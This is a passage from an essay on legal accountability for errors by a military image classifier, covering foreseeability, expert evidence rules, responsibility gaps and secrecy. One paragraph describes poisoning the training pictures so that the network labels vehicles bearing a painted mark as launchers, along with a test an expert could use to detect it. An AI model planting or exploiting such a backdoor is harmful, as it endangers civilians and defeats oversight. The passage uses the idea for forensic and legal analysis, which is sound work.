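The third version depends on how precisely someone must foresee a failure. Nobody had foreseen the carpet, but everyone knew that the classifier would misjudge some objects that were missing from its tests. That general knowledge is almost certainly not enough for a criminal conviction, but negligence law requires less. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case of 1963, workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and an unforeseeable explosion burned a boy. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury. By the same reasoning,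 a developer might be negligent for never testing buses with loads on their roofs, if the immunities did not bar the claim.

In all three versions, the deciding evidence concerns what people knew or could have found out. None requires an explanation of the label "launcher".

### When a court does need to look inside

Courts may also have to decide whether a machine malfunctioned, which foreseeability cannot settle. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, largely because a computer system called Horizon showed money missing from their accounts. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The defendants needed to know what the software had done, but in most cases only people at the Post Office or its supplier could find out. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could create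 false shortfalls, and the supplier's own log of known errors was important evidence.

An operator might also tell a court that they rejected the flag and the munition launched anyway. In that case the system's inner workings matter a great deal, but the relevant part is probably the launch software and its logs, not the deep network.

A hidden design defect is a better counterexample. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over a fatal crash in which a Toyota accelerated without the driver intending it. An expert who had examined the source code testified that a fault could stop the task that controlled the throttle. There was no direct record of that fault in the crash, but the jury accepted that the software was defective. Similarly, an expert could show that the classifier trained on desert pictures relies on sand. That would help prove that a competent developer should have noticed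 this, even if no earlier report had mentioned wet fields.

Tampering is the strongest reason to examine the inside of the network. Investigators can compare a digital fingerprint of the installed network with the approved version's. If the fingerprints match, nobody changed the network after approval. But someone could have altered the training pictures before approval so that the network labels any vehicle with a certain painted mark as a launcher. The approved version would then contain the flaw, yet its test results might be excellent, and every officer could honestly say that they had no warning. To decide whether to focus on the commander or a saboteur, the court needs to know what the network learned and from which pictures.

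Courts need foreseeability more than explanation when they decide guilt, but this is less reliably true when they decide facts or defects. Even for facts and defects, an explanation of the single output is seldom the best evidence. To test for a planted mark, for example, an expert can add the mark to 200 pictures of ordinary lorries and count how many the system newly flags.

### Would a court admit the explanation?

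In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges may consider whether a method can be tested, what its known error rate is, whether other experts have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it.

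An expert who offered a saliency map of the bus would have trouble with several of these. The opposing expert could run another method and quite possibly get a different map, since explanations of the same prediction often disagree. Researchers widely use these methods but also publish evidence against them, so acceptance in the field isn't enough. The method has an error rate only if someone has tested it on cases with a known cause.

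A court could ask for that test. Engineers could train copies of the classifier to rely on different known features, such as sand, carpet or a painted mark, and give the expert 50 copies without saying which feature each one relies on. If the expert's method identifies the right feature in 46 of them, its error rate is 8%, which a judge can weigh. Both sides should name their method before running it on the bus, so that neither can pick the map that best suits its case.

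The tests on loaded and empty buses would be much easier to defend, because the other side can repeat them with its own photographs.

American judges have already heard from experts who relied on AI they could not explain. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a financial expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot but could not recall his prompts or say how the program worked. The New York judge asked Copilot the same question on three court computers, got three different figures, and held that AI-generated evidence needs a reliability hearing before admission. In the same year, a Washington State judge excluded a video that a party had sharpened with AI, partly because the method was opaque. Neither case involved a saliency map or any other technique for explaining a network, so they are only a rough guide to how a court would treat such a technique.

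#### The stalled Rule 707

The rules are less clear if no expert testifies. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that experts must already show that their AI tools are reliable, but no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit (reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

A committee of judges and lawyers proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The first draft applied the tests of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. The revised draft in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, is limited to artificial intelligence and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output.

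The draft's explanatory note comes close to settling whether courts need explanation or tested behaviour. If nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the judge should in most cases find that its method has not met the standard. But the party offering the result can overcome this by having an expert show how the system was trained and by proving a low error rate, for example through validation studies. Under the note, judges should also ask whether the system was validated in similar circumstances and whether anyone can reproduce the output. The note's account of opacity is a little odd, since it attributes the problem to machines that learn to program themselves, and deep networks are opaque even when engineers control every step of training. The practical test is still sensible, because a classifier's 2% error rate in the desert would not satisfy it for a strike in wet fields.

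The rule could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee decided in May 2026 not to seek a new round of public comment, and in June its parent committee sent the draft back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is needed at all, for which LCJ wrote *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as edging towards shelving the project.

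Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The committee thinks it probably doesn't apply to AI at present, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's approach is attractive in the warehouse case because a court would treat a language model's account of why it called a building an ammunition depot with the same suspicion as a stranger's remark repeated in court.

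These rules would not usually exclude the classifier's label in the bus case. A lawyer could offer the label to prove what the operator saw before approving the strike, and for that purpose it is relevant even though it was wrong. Its reliability would matter if the lawyer offered it to prove that the vehicle was a launcher. The ICC has no equivalent of Rule 702. Its judges have wide freedom to admit evidence and decide afterwards how much weight to give it, so they might admit a weak saliency map and then give it very little weight.

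### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Sparrow argued that no one can fairly be blamed when such a weapon commits an atrocity, because the programmer did not choose the attack, the commander could not predict it, and punishing the machine is meaningless. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) describes the legal version of the gap, in which no human has the guilty mind that the crime requires because an algorithm carried out the conduct or a person relied on one to do so.

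Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, objects that war already has responsibility gaps. If a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or a soldier honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, nobody is criminally responsible. In Heller's view, autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen these gaps, and they may narrow them if they misidentify fewer targets.

In a 2025 reply to Heller, Bo doubts that anyone can make the comparison, because armies lack good statistics on human targeting errors and most military AI works with people. In the bus case, a setting, a display and a network all contributed, so it makes little sense to assign the error to either the human or the machine. Bo also rejects the idea that existing gaps are inevitable. Calling every bad strike a mistake can hide failures that the whole organisation keeps repeating.

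Heller is right that a failure nobody could have foreseen raises no new problem of criminal law. The law would treat it like a hidden crack in an artillery shell. Bo's argument is stronger for failures that each person could partly foresee. The engineer knew that the test set was narrow, the supervisor knew that the threshold was low, and the commander knew that operators had 20 seconds. Each can blame the others, and it may be that none of them knew enough to be guilty.

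Convicting the operator would be an unsatisfactory way to fill that gap. Bo cites research on aviation accidents in which investigators and the public kept blaming pilots after automation had taken over much of the flying. Showing other operators the recorded screen could help a court avoid the same mistake.

Lowering the mental standard would close only part of the responsibility gap. Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of another article by Bo, finds that even the lower standard of dolus eventualis might not be met in most cases where people and machines work together, because autonomy changes what the people involved can perceive. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, warns that someone may choose an unpredictable system in order to commit a crime, then argue that they were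 never aware of what it would do. A clear order or message showing that the person meant to kill civilians should defeat that argument, but such evidence does not always exist.

Compensation without proof of fault would cover cases that criminal law cannot. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for certain harms to civilians in armed conflict. Families of the bus passengers would not need to prove what the commander knew or how the network worked. Getting states to accept such a system would be difficult.

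### A legal duty to be explicable

In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, the advocacy group Article 36 proposes addressing the problem earlier, through a legal requirement that people be able to understand and explain how a weapon system functions. This requirement would prohibit some kinds of system, give weapons reviewers something to examine, and help courts judge the use of the rest. The group points to civilian rules that already require explanations for people harmed by automated data processing.

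The proposal's best feature is that its duty would apply during development, when it could force an army to keep its training sets. A court cannot order an army to recover a training set that it deleted three years ago. The duty would also help in the tampering and design-defect cases, where test results alone can mislead.

The effect of a legal duty to explain a military AI system's outputs depends on what counts as an explanation. If a state could comply by attaching a heat map to everything the system flags, the duty would produce very little accountability. If the duty required a complete and faithful account of every output, it would rule out most deep networks, including some that result in fewer civilian deaths than the alternatives. A narrower duty would require an army to preserve every fielded version of the system and let an independent expert run it on disputed inputs. An army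 could comply with that duty now, and a court could tell whether it had.

### Deeks on judges and secrecy

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that courts should demand explanations and work out the details case by case. A judge reviewing a government agency's rule may want a general account of the model, its data and its error rate, while a convicted person may want to know whether their risk score would fall if they had one fewer arrest. Developers would then build the kinds of explanation that courts found useful, without relying on a single statutory definition that new technology would soon make outdated.

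Deeks also suggests that experts in a product liability case could build a decision tree that accurately reconstructs a self-driving car's decisions. This is too optimistic for a deep network that interprets images, because a tree simple enough for a jury to understand could misrepresent how the network behaved in the disputed accident.

Courts have sometimes accepted much less than Deeks wants. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's risk score even though its formula was a trade secret. It required written warnings about the score's limits and said the score could not determine the sentence. Judges have also had almost no chance to develop rules on explanations for weapons case by case, because there have been no prosecutions and most civil claims have been dismissed at the start.

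Deeks takes up that problem in a later book, *The Double Black Box* (2025). The outer box is the secrecy of national security work, and the inner one is the opacity of AI. Patel (2025) reviews the book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* and describes how the two boxes reinforce each other. Government lawyers who have to judge a system's legality may be unable to trace its training data, particularly if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not learn that AI played any part in an incident, and so may not know to investigate it.

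Deeks proposes an expert oversight board with access to secret information and a law that would restrict high-risk uses and require reports to Congress. Patel supports much of this but doubts that the reporting would work as planned. Existing reporting systems, such as the one for covert action, are designed for distinct events, while a system that supports battlefield command may run all day. Patel also expects public explanations from the Pentagon to be vague unless Congress demands specifics.

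Government secrecy is often a greater obstacle for a court than the technical difficulty of explaining a system. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of a military aircraft asked for the accident report. The government said the report contained secrets about equipment on board, and the Supreme Court let it withhold the report even from the judge. When the report became public around fifty years later, it contained little that was secret and described maintenance failures that the widows had been unable to cite in court.

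The Supreme Court noted in *Reynolds* that the government cannot prosecute someone while withholding evidence they need for their defence. An operator on trial over the bus would therefore have a better chance of obtaining the classifier's logs than the passengers' families in a civil suit. In a 2019 article, Deeks suggests that judges could protect trade secrets by examining an algorithm privately or appointing independent reviewers bound to confidentiality. Similarly, for a classified system, an expert with security clearance could run the picture of the bus through the classifier again and tell the court whether it got the same label, what the display showed and which warnings were off, without disclosing the weights.
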